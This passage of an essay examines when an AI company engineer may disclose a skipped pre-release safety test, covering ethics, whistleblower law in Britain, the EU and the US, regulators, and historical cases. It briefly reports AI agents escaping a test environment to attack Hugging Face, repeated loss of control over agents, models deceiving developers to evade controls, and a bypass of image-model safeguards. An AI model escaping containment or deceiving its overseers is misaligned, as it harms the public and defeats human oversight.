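Delmas calls this kind of wrong "political vigilantism". She thinks other considerations can outweigh the duty when the state is hiding serious wrongdoing, or policies that the public ought to know about and debate. The insider should also generally try lawful routes first, unless she has reason to think them useless, and take serious precautions to limit the harm. Delmas presents these as constraints that usually apply, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

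In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political theorist Rahul Sagar objects that an insider has no standing to decide what the public ought to know. Somebody has to weigh the value of publicity against the damage to national security, he argues, and voters have given that job to officials they can hold to account. A leaker has no such mandate and may know only some of the relevant facts, so her opinion that the public should know carries no authority, even if it is correct. But because officials can use secrecy to hide their own abuses, Sagar would accept some leaks that reveal such abuses on strong evidence and disclose no more than they need to.

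Delmas answers the objection partly by noting that past leaks mostly responded to gaps in public knowledge that hardly anyone would defend, but this offers little reassurance about the next leak. Her better reply is that citizens sometimes have to judge for themselves whether secrecy should be respected, just as they sometimes have to judge whether a law deserves obedience. She also thinks deluded leakers pose almost no risk if they try lawful routes and take care to limit the harm. This seems too optimistic, since a deluded leaker may also misjudge which details are harmful.

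Other philosophers look to the public interest to justify a leak. Eric Boot, in *The Ethics of Whistleblowing* (2019), also regards publishing classified information as a wrong that needs outweighing, and gives most weight to serious government wrongdoing. *A justification of whistleblowing*, the paper by Manohar Kumar and Daniele Santoro discussed earlier, also starts from the public interest. In AI, much depends on how broadly the public interest is defined. If it requires wrongdoing, the engineer has to rely on her company's broken promise. If a serious risk to people's safety is enough, she could disclose an untested danger even if the company had promised nothing.

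The first premise of Delmas's argument does not apply to a private company, because no electorate gave the engineer's managers the power to decide what the public may learn about their product's risks. Any presumption against her disclosure has to rest on something else, such as her confidentiality agreement, the loyalty she owes her employer, or the harm she might do. Delmas doubts that a promise of secrecy can settle the matter, because a promise's moral weight depends partly on what was promised. Unlike a promise to protect trade secrets, a promise to keep quiet about a danger to strangers seems to carry little weight.

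Media Defence, an organisation that intervened in *Halet*, argued that the duty of loyalty is weaker in the private sector, because a company pursues profit while a state is supposed to pursue the public good. The Luxembourg government replied that the public also has less interest in private-sector information than in what a civil servant reveals, so courts should not relax the criteria for justifying disclosure. This may hold for most companies, but it is much less persuasive for a frontier developer, whose decision to release a model can affect people in many countries who had no say in it.

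Sagar's premise about partial knowledge does apply to the engineer. She may not know that the company hired a contractor to run an equivalent test, just as an intelligence analyst may not know why an operation is secret. His premise about mandates also counts against her to some extent because, like her managers, she has no democratic authority to decide for the public. Some information inside an AI company may also be a state secret. If officials have classified the results of a national security review of the model, Sagar's full argument applies to those results, but still not to the crossed-out test on the project schedule.

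### When the narrower recipient cannot act

Necessity requires an insider to choose a narrower recipient only if that recipient can achieve the aim. Suppose the institute cannot delay the release and has no influence over anyone who can. Telling it would do less harm than telling the press, but it would not delay the release, so necessity alone gives the engineer no reason to choose the institute over the press. The court reasoned in much the same way in *Guja*, where it asked whether the employee had any other effective means of remedying the wrongdoing.

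She should still consider telling several narrow recipients, because the institute, a legislator's aide and an outside evaluator might together achieve as much as a reporter could, with less harm. In the earlier table, telling the institute added 0.05 to the chance of a delay, and telling the legislator added 0.02. Even if those figures can be added, the total of 0.07 is less than half the 0.15 from telling the press, so necessity doesn't rule out the press.

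This reasoning can be applied too generously. A wider disclosure will often be slightly more effective than a narrow one, so if every slight advantage counts, necessity will hardly ever restrict anyone. Suppose telling a regulator would raise the chance of a delay by 0.14 and do 1 point of harm. Telling the press would raise it by 0.15, so it would still pass the necessity test. But if a delay is worth 100 points, the extra 0.01 is worth only 1 point, while going to the press would do 11 points of extra harm. Choosing the press would clearly be a mistake if the two options were otherwise equal.

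Applying balance to each step from a narrower recipient to a wider one catches this mistake. The wider disclosure has to do enough additional good to justify its additional harm. With the figures in the earlier table, moving from the institute to the press before the release adds 14.5 points of expected good and 11 points of harm, so the engineer can narrowly justify it. After the release, the same move adds only 4.5 points of good and the same 11 points of harm, so she can't justify it.

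As with likely effectiveness, the result depends on how she describes her aim. If the aim is simply to inform the public, she will seem to need the press whatever the facts are, so she should ask instead whether the public needs to know in order to prevent the harm. (Someone who thinks that the public has a right to know about the risk, whether or not knowing changes anything, is making a different argument, and has to defend that right directly.)

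### Letting someone competent test the claim

Even if the institute cannot delay anything, the engineer may have a good reason to contact it first. Nobody outside the company has checked her claim. She could be wrong about whether the company skipped the test, or about how much that matters, and a news story based on a mistake would do harm for no benefit. A body that understands the evidence can find such a mistake without any power over the company.

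This is a reason to check before publishing, whether or not the institute is an alternative to the press. Suppose a news story would be worth 30 if the engineer is right and minus 20 if she is wrong, and she has a 70% chance of being right. The expected value of publishing now is 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 20 = 15. If an expert could first tell her for certain whether she is right, and she published only if she was, the expected value would be 0.7 × 30 = 21. A check that took no time would be worth the difference, 6. But if the release was closer by the time she had the answer, and this reduced the value of a correct story from 30 to 20, the expected value of waiting would be 14, and she would do better to publish now.

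The court held in *Halet* that insiders must also verify their information as far as the circumstances permit. They do not have to prove it is true when they report it, and they do not lose protection merely because it later turns out to be false. The court's 2026 summary describes *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), in which a doctor filed a criminal complaint accusing a colleague of euthanasia. He acted in good faith, but the accusation was unfounded and he had not checked it as carefully as he could have. The court found that his dismissal did not violate his freedom of expression, so even an insider who tells only the authorities can lose protection by failing to check.

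The engineer may not need an official body to check her concern. She can look for evidence that the company ran the test under another name or postponed it. An independent specialist could tell her how serious the omission is, perhaps without learning which company is involved. An institute or outside evaluator that has already examined the company's models could probably do more, but asking the company about the test could reveal that somebody has talked. If the evaluator never tells her its conclusion, she will have lost time without learning whether she was right, so before she hands over the schedule, she should ask whether she will get an answer and by what date.

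## Graduated escalation: when to start with a narrow audience and when to skip it

Graduated escalation means telling a narrow audience first and a wider one only if the first fails to act. For the engineer, that means writing to an institute and going to a reporter only if the institute does nothing. Telling the institute first does little harm and might be enough, but every step takes time, and she has a month. British and European lawmakers have written versions of this approach into law, with exceptions for people who have good reason to skip a step.

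### The ladder in British and European law

Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who disclose information that they reasonably believe is in the public interest and tends to show one of several listed failures. These include crimes, breaches of legal duty, and danger to anyone's health or safety, whether or not the danger is illegal. Sections 43C to 43H set conditions that mostly get stricter as the audience gets wider.

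| Section | Recipient | What the worker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 43C | The employer, or someone else responsible for the failure | Nothing further |
| 43D | A legal adviser | To be seeking legal advice |
| 43E | A government minister | To work for a person or body that ministers appointed |
| 43F | A "prescribed person", meaning a regulator or other recipient on an official list | A reasonable belief that the matter is within that recipient's remit and the information is substantially true |
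| 43G | Anyone else, including the press | The conditions set out below |
| 43H | Anyone else, if the failure is exceptionally serious | A shorter set of conditions |

Under section 43G, the worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in all the circumstances. At least one of these must also hold:

- She reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she tells the employer or a prescribed person.
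- No prescribed person covers the matter, and she reasonably believes that her employer is likely to conceal or destroy the evidence if she raises it internally.
- She has already told her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing.

A tribunal deciding whether she acted reasonably looks at whom she told, how serious the failure is and whether it is likely to continue. If she had reported it before, the tribunal also considers what the employer or regulator did about it, or could reasonably have been expected to do. Section 43H drops the three alternatives but keeps the requirements about truth, personal gain and reasonableness.

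If the engineer worked in London, her complaint to her manager would already satisfy the third alternative, so she could go to a reporter without trying a regulator first. She would still have to persuade a tribunal that doing so was reasonable. The second alternative covers cases where there is no authority to report to, but only if the worker fears that the evidence will be concealed or destroyed.

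The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers breaches of EU law in certain fields. Article 7 tells member states to encourage internal reporting first, where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the employee sees no risk of retaliation. Article 10 nevertheless lets her go straight to an authority, so the internal step is optional. Article 15 protects her for going public in either of two situations:

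1. She has reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The authority normally has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.
2. She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as a risk of irreversible damage. It is also enough if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have a low prospect of success in the particular circumstances, for example because the authority may be colluding with the company.

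With the release one month away, an engineer in Brussels could not wait three months, so she would need the second route. An untested model might count as an imminent danger, especially if the developer planned to let anyone download it, since nobody could then recall the copies. But she would be relying on a court to agree with her afterwards. An engineer in London would face a similar risk over what was reasonable.

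### Which recipients the AI rules cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects frontier developers' employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) put the threshold for a catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. They criticise the law for also requiring the harm to come about in one of a few listed ways.

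Since August 2026, Article 87 of the EU AI Act has applied the Whistleblower Directive to infringements of the Act.

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former employees and contractors nationwide. They could report a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to be illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help the AI employees who called for a "right to warn" in 2024, because the risks they feared were not yet against the law.

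The bill has not passed, and Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending on November 5. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups have written in support to the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Grassley's may well have been one of them. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress starts in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

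| Recipient | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, Article 87 | Proposed US Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager, or a colleague able to deal with the problem | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regulator or prosecutor | The state Attorney General or a federal authority | The competent authorities, including the EU's AI Office | Yes |
| Safety institute | Probably, if it is a federal body | Only if it is a competent authority | Unclear |
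| Legislator | Unclear for Congress; state legislators not listed | Only on the conditions for going public | Any member or committee of Congress |
| Outside evaluator | No | Only on the conditions for going public | No |
| Journalist or the public | No | Only on the conditions for going public | No |

Jurisdictions differ most in how they treat legislators. The American bill would treat a member of Congress the same as a regulator. Britain similarly includes members of the House of Commons on its list of prescribed persons, for any matter that another recipient on the list covers. In the EU, by contrast, the directive's preamble mentions elected officials alongside the media and civil society organisations as people through whom someone might make information public. A private letter to a legislator in Brussels could therefore have to meet the same conditions as a newspaper interview.

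Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* calls the bill's range of recipients very broad, which is fair with respect to officials, though safety institutes may not be covered. The bill lists regulatory and law enforcement agencies, and the American institute does not regulate anyone. It is presumably a "federal authority" under SB 53, however, because it belongs to the Commerce Department.

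Disclosures to outside evaluators have less protection. Ganz and Koch want the law to protect evaluators' staff as potential whistleblowers, but neither American text lists evaluators as recipients. The engineer could probably talk to METR safely only if her company had authorised staff to do so. That is a pity, because an evaluator may be the recipient best able to tell her whether the skipped test matters.

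Neither American text protects a disclosure to a reporter. Ganz and Koch note that international best practice protects public disclosure of urgent or grave dangers, but they call such protection "unprecedented in the US" and do not recommend it. "Unprecedented" is slightly too strong, because federal employees have some protection. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter that his agency was taking marshals off long overnight flights. MacLean had first gone to a supervisor and an inspector general's office, and the agency reversed its decision within a day of the story. No equivalent federal law protects staff at AI companies.

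Trade secret law also favours disclosure to officials. LawAI explains that someone who reveals a trade secret is immune from liability if she does so in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer could not rely on this immunity if she gave the schedule to a newspaper.

Her legal position in California depends on where the company promised to run the test. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the framework included the test, skipping it was probably a violation, and she could report it to the state Attorney General. If her job has nothing to do with safety incidents, SB 53 does not protect her, but section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects any employee who reports a violation of law to the government or internally. If the company made the promise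 only in a blog post, she would find it much harder to show that skipping the test broke a law.

### Arguments for and against starting narrow

The best argument for starting with a narrow audience is that publicity cannot be undone, whereas an engineer who first tells an official can still go to a reporter a week later. The order matters most when she might be wrong, because the official could catch her mistake before a false story is published.

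A company may find it easier to correct something quietly. Its managers can reinstate a test without admitting that they removed it, whereas a public accusation gives them a reason to defend removing it. If disclosing to a narrow audience fails, the whistleblower has evidence that she tried it, which helps her under the British and European rules and may make her story more attractive to a reporter.

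The main drawback of starting with a narrow audience is delay. The first recipient may also alert the company, even in good faith, because it is hard to check the claim without asking about it.

Starting with a narrow audience is hardest to defend when that audience has no power to act. The officials who run President Trump's voluntary early-access scheme, for example, cannot block a launch. The engineer might learn something from them, but if she already knows her claim is right, waiting for their answer mostly uses up time.

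### What delay costs

Suppose success is worth 100 points. Telling a narrow recipient has a 0.2 chance of success and does 1 point of harm. Telling the press has a 0.4 chance of success and does 15 points of harm. If the engineer goes straight to the press, her expected gain is 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25 points.

If she starts with the narrow recipient, that step is worth 0.2 × 100 − 1 = 19. In the 80% of cases where it fails, she goes to the press later. Let d be the share of the benefit that survives the delay, so that a successful story is now worth 100d:

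Expected gain from going in order = 19 + 0.8 × (40d − 15) = 7 + 32d

This exceeds 25 if d is above about 0.56. The ladder yields 39 if waiting loses none of the benefit and 23 if it loses half. If the benefit fell evenly to zero over the 30 days before the release, the engineer could give the narrow recipient about 13 days before the ladder's value dropped below 25. The real decline is probably less even, because a reporter needs time to check the story and the company needs time to react.

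The calculation assumes that the first step does not affect the second, but it often does. Suppose d is 0.8 and the ladder yields about 33. If the narrow recipient alerts the company, and the company's preparations cut the chance of success through the press from 0.4 to 0.25, the ladder yields 23, and she should have gone to the press at once. If instead an official's failure to act strengthens the story and raises that chance to 0.5, the ladder yields 39.

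She could also tell both on the same day. If their chances are independent, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52, and the total harm is 16, so the expected gain is 36. The ladder beats this only if d is above about 0.91, which on the even decline means waiting less than three days. The threshold is this high because going in order saves only 3 points of harm on average, by making the news story unnecessary one time in five. Telling both at once gives up the chance to have an official catch a mistake, and some officials may stop talking to her once a reporter is involved. Still, with a deadline this close, it may be a better option than the usual two, going in order or going straight to the press.

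### Setting a deadline

A narrow audience can stall, sometimes unintentionally, and an insider who hasn't set a deadline can easily end up waiting until after the release. The standard remedy in software security is to report a flaw privately to the company that makes the software, then publish it after a fixed period. Project Zero, a Google security research team, allows 90 days. If the company issues a patch in time, the team normally waits another 30 days so users can install it. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the company gets only seven days.

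Publishing a software flaw seems to make companies fix it sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a company about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

The EU directive similarly can protect public disclosure when an authority fails to act in time. Ganz and Koch recommend that other lawmakers set time limits like the directive's, which are seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give substantive feedback. They argue that without such limits, potential whistleblowers tend to believe that nothing will happen. The engineer could use the seven-day limit but not the three-month one. She might tell an official that she will reconsider her options on day ten unless the company has agreed to run the test.

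The consequence of missing a deadline matters as much as the deadline's length. The American AI Security Act, a House bill introduced in November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a covered model, with a possible 30-day extension. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer could generally deploy the model only after acting on the agency's recommendations, but could also deploy it if the government missed its deadline. A slow official would therefore help the company, whereas an insider who sets a deadline tells a reporter about the test if the official misses it.

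The comparison with software fails when there is no patch. Publishing a software flaw after 90 days is tolerable because, in most cases, users can protect themselves by then. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon and its developer knows no reliable way to remove that ability, publishing the method on day 90 protects nobody. If people have already downloaded the model, releasing a corrected version doesn't remove their copies. In such cases, whoever found the danger should publish at most that it exists and that the developer has not dealt with it by the deadline, and should share the method only with people who can study it. Project Zero adopted a partial version of this in 2025, when it began publicly naming the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw.

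The engineer is in a better position than this because the company can run the test, which is something like a patch. But she lacks the security researcher's independence. Researchers don't work for the company they are pressing, and they can usually show a flaw to anyone with a copy of the software. If she gives her own employer a date, she identifies herself, and the company's lawyers may treat the message as a threat. It is safer to give the date to the outside recipient, preferably after talking to her own lawyer.

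### The order in which whistleblowers report

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of 30 cases from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases span 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last one outside. This seems to support graduated escalation, or at least to show that whistleblowers practise it.

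Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is biased towards famous cases and contains only successful ones. They still think the drift outwards is probably real, because Vandekerckhove and Phillips also found it among callers to the British advice line. But only about 10% of those callers began outside their organisation, compared with 50% of the famous whistleblowers. People who start with a reporter are presumably more likely to end up on a list of notable cases, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how often insiders start outside their organisation.

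The high figure for last reports should also be interpreted cautiously. Whistleblowers often stop reporting once somebody acts, so in a sample of successes the last recipient will tend to be effective.

The British callers' experience suggests that ordinary employees escalate slowly, since most were still reporting internally on their third attempt, despite the poor results from line managers. Some probably had good reasons, such as a new manager or a fear of losing their jobs. Distrust of the next recipient may be another reason. Beri and Baker found that at least 40% of their whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on a report but reported anyway.

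Slow escalation is more practical when the problem persists. In the 19 of Beri and Baker's cases where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end, it typically lasted about three years. An insider with that much time could try several recipients in turn and still stop most of the harm.

### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, took his concerns to most of the possible recipients in just over three months. In December 2023 he found that he could get around the safeguards on DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer. The product was already in public use, and he thought it produced violent and sexual images too readily. GeekWire and CNBC reported what followed, relying partly on his account.

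He first reported the problem inside Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI. He contacted OpenAI and got no reply. In mid-December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3. Microsoft's legal department told him to take it down, and he did. Neither his reports to the two companies nor his public letter had produced any other visible result by then.

At the end of January 2024, after fake sexual images of Taylor Swift had spread online, Jones wrote to members of Congress and to the Attorney General of Washington State. He later met staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. Microsoft and OpenAI both said that his technique had not bypassed their safety systems. Microsoft had tightened its image generator in January, but after 404 Media reported that people were using it to make images like those of Swift, so Jones's letters probably had little to do with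 the change.

On March 6 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board. CNBC published his account and examples of the images the same day. By March 8 Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts CNBC had described and added a warning that repeated violations could lead to suspension. He had asked Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards, but it did not. CNBC found that some other prompts still produced violent images.

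The news story probably had more effect than the letters, because the company blocked prompts that had appeared in the story, and two days is very little time for a regulator to act. But he contacted three recipients at once, and his earlier steps may have helped, because a reporter could say that he had already tried his employer, OpenAI and Congress, and had letters to prove it.

His LinkedIn post reached the public without the preparation a reporter can add, and he took it down when his employer objected. The public was his third audience at that point, and he achieved nothing visible. When he turned to the public again, as his last audience, he got a partial result. How he reached the public seems to have mattered more than how early he did so.

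Jones could spend three months on this because Copilot Designer was already on sale and each improvement would still protect future users. If the engineer took as long, her model would have been out for two months before anything changed.

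## Reporting to regulators, safety institutes and outside evaluators

Shane Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies for deceiving their customers but has no say in which AI models go on sale. Most official bodies that an AI insider could write to have similar limits. They differ in whether they accept reports from employees, what they can force a company to hand over, and what they can stop.

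| Body | Takes reports from insiders? | What it can compel | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, through an online tool | Documents and access to models | Sales of a model in the EU |
| California Attorney General | Yes | Documents and answers, by subpoena | Nothing without a court order |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Only about critical safety incidents | Incident reports and risk summaries | Nothing |
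| New York, from January 2027 | Probably | Incident reports and published safety plans | Nothing without a court order |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Yes | Documents and testimony | Deceptive or unfair practices, usually after a long case |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Yes, sometimes with a reward | Documents and testimony | Fraud on investors |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No obvious channel | Nothing | Nothing |
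| UK AI Security Institute | No obvious channel | Nothing | Nothing |
| Outside evaluators such as METR | Only as far as the developer allows | Nothing | Nothing |

A body that can require a company to hand over information but can't stop it from acting may still help the engineer, because a company that expects officials to ask for its test results has a reason to run tests.

### The EU AI Office

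The AI Office, part of the European Commission, comes closest to a licensing authority. Developers don't need its permission to release a model. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office opened a secure reporting tool for whistleblowers in November 2025, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

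These powers also apply to companies outside Europe. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide METR published for staff at AI developers, the Act's safety requirements cover any company that used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the Office grants a waiver. The engineer's employer is almost certainly covered if it sells in Europe, so she could use the tool from an office in San Francisco.

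She would have a lot to report. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test each new frontier model unless it is similar to a model already known to be safe enough. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days (four weeks) with a model before its release. If her company has signed the Code and no outside evaluator has started work a month before the release, officials could confirm this by asking one question.

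She has less legal protection than the Office's powers might suggest. Kodama and Chen note that the EU's rules against retaliation cover employees whose contracts come under EU law, and hers presumably doesn't. Signatories to the Code have promised not to punish anyone who informs the authorities about systemic risks, but an American employee might struggle to enforce a promise her employer made to the Commission.

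The Office does not appear to have publicly fined a frontier developer or taken a model off the market. It has had these powers for only four months, so this is weak evidence about how it will use them. A full evaluation would probably take longer than the engineer has. Her best hope is that an official will ask for the missing results and so persuade the company to run the test.

### California and New York

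Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53, and he can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) explains. The law's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one skipped test would be less than a day's revenue for even the smallest of them. The law gives the Attorney General no power to delay a release.

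California's Office of Emergency Services collects reports of critical safety incidents. Its page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file them confidentially. The incidents include injuries from a loss of control over a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. Under the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, a report must give the date of the incident and the reasons it qualifies. The engineer who knows about a skipped test can't provide these, because a skipped test is not a critical safety incident.

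The office would better suit someone who knew that a model had already subverted its controls and that the company had kept quiet about it. Officials may share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). However, the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027, so the insider may never find out whether anyone acted on her report.

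Bonta, the Attorney General, has gone further by using older and broader laws. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) invited anyone with information about this incident "or any similar cybersecurity incidents or risks" to contact his office. That wording also covers employees of other developers.

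California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers a community. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major lab has found, and that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court had ruled on the claims when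 IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

If the state's account of those subpoenas is accurate, the power to compel documents is less useful than it seems when officials don't know which documents exist. An insider can tell them. A company can answer a demand for "all records about safety testing" with blog posts, but it would have trouble doing so if the demand named the project schedule and the week someone crossed out the test.

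The suit also suggests that a promise made only in a blog post may be easier to enforce than it appears. California's unfair competition law covers misleading statements to the public, and SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The company could reply that it meant to run the test when it made the promise. That reply is much weaker if the promise stayed on its website after the company dropped the test from its schedule, so the engineer should record when the test was dropped and when the promise was online.

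Bonta filed his suit seven weeks after the subpoena and four months after the attack. To act before a release that is a month away, he would have to ask a judge for an emergency order. The judge would want evidence of imminent harm, and a crossed-out test does not provide it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, except that it gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident and requires more detail in their published safety frameworks. The state is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office will have staff assigned to follow frontier developers, so it may understand a technical warning better than a general prosecutor would, but it has no record yet.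 Section 740 of the state's existing Labor Law already protects employees who tell a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

Congress could override some of these state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. According to a summary one of its sponsors issued on November 19, the bill would leave more protective state laws in place, so its effect on California is unclear. If section 9(b) displaced the duty to follow a published framework, the engineer would lose the rule that most clearly makes skipping the test illegal in California. She would gain the bill's federal assessments and audits, which a federal department would enforce. Whether insiders would be better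 off depends on how willing federal officials are to act.

### The FTC and the SEC

The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In 2020 it accused the video-call company Zoom of telling users that their calls had stronger encryption than they did, and Zoom agreed to set up a security programme and have outsiders assess it. A developer that advertises a safety test it didn't run could face a similar case. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this sort, and its investigations often last more than a year. It is mainly useful to the engineer because it handles broken public promises, whether or not SB 53 applies.

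The SEC is a plausible recipient only if the company misled investors, for example by falsely telling them during a funding round that it tests every model before release. Unlike the other agencies, the SEC can pay whistleblowers. Someone whose original information leads to more than $1 million in penalties may receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, according to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Debevoise.

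A reward from the SEC is unlikely any time soon. Debevoise found that the agency's payments to whistleblowers fell steeply to $60 million in its 2025 financial year, and that under its current chairman it had brought only one fraud case involving AI by March 2026. The SEC had also cut back on enforcing the rule that forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report to the agency.

### What safety institutes can do with a warning

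The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, have had their best results from working quietly with developers. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over a user's session, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. The British institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. No regulator could have got the flaws fixed much faster, but OpenAI had invited both bodies to look for problems and wanted to know what they found.

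An insider may warn a safety institute that her company has decided not to run a test. If the institute presses the company too hard, or seems to be collecting tips from its staff, the company might give it less access to all its later models. The institute's officials could reasonably decide that protecting their access matters more than one missed test, and they might be right.

The British institute also does not appear to be on the official list of prescribed persons, so an employee in London who told it about a danger would probably have to meet the stricter conditions that apply to telling a newspaper. This seems perverse, since members of Parliament are on the list and would usually have to ask someone else whether an AI danger is real.

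General regulators have subpoenas and penalties but need to find a breach of an existing rule before they can use them. Suppose the engineer writes to the Attorney General that her company has dropped its evaluation of whether a model can copy itself to outside servers. A consumer protection lawyer there may not know whether that is serious. If the engineer instead quotes the sentence in the company's framework that promises the evaluation, and attaches the schedule, the lawyer can see the problem without knowing anything about AI.

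That approach requires a broken promise to quote. If an employee's company has kept every commitment but still built something she believes is dangerous, her information is much more useful to a safety institute than to a lawyer, who can do very little with it. Of the bodies in the table, only the AI Office clearly has both technical staff and the power to restrict a model because of the risk itself.

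An insider can partly make up for this by writing to both bodies. The engineer could report the breach to the Attorney General, send the technical explanation to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and tell each that she has written to the other. The Attorney General's lawyers would then know whom to ask about the test. The centre would know that an office with subpoena power was already involved, so it could answer questions without confronting the company itself.

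### Theranos and the laboratory inspectors

The case of the blood-testing company Theranos is an example of a warning reaching a body with both expertise and power. Erika Cheung worked in the company's California laboratory, where she saw quality checks fail and staff discard inconvenient results. She left in 2014, and in September 2015 she wrote to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that issues the certificate medical laboratories need to test patients' samples.

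Inspectors from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) arrived at Theranos within days of a complaint. In January 2016 CMS told the company that some of its practices put patients in immediate jeopardy, and in July it revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, from running a laboratory for two years. The inspectors knew what a failed quality check meant, could demand the records, and did not have to prove that any particular patient had come to harm.

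Cheung's letter probably doesn't deserve all the credit. CMS described its visit as both a response to a complaint and a routine recertification, so some inspection was due anyway. She had also spoken to John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal*, whose first article on Theranos appeared in October 2015, while the inspection was still under way. The letter may have mattered most by directing inspectors to the records they needed to check, since a laboratory that has passed earlier inspections can often pass another without that guidance.

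Even this success took ten months from the letter to the revocation. At that speed, the engineer's model would have been on sale for nine months before anyone withdrew it. Theranos was already testing patients, so CMS could not just withhold permission and had to build a case for making the company stop testing.

### Jeffrey Wigand and the limits of jurisdiction

Jeffrey Wigand was head of research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson until it dismissed him in 1993. The following year he secretly helped the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) understand how cigarette makers controlled nicotine. In 1996 the FDA issued rules restricting the sale and advertising of cigarettes to young people, on the theory that nicotine was a drug and cigarettes were devices for delivering it.

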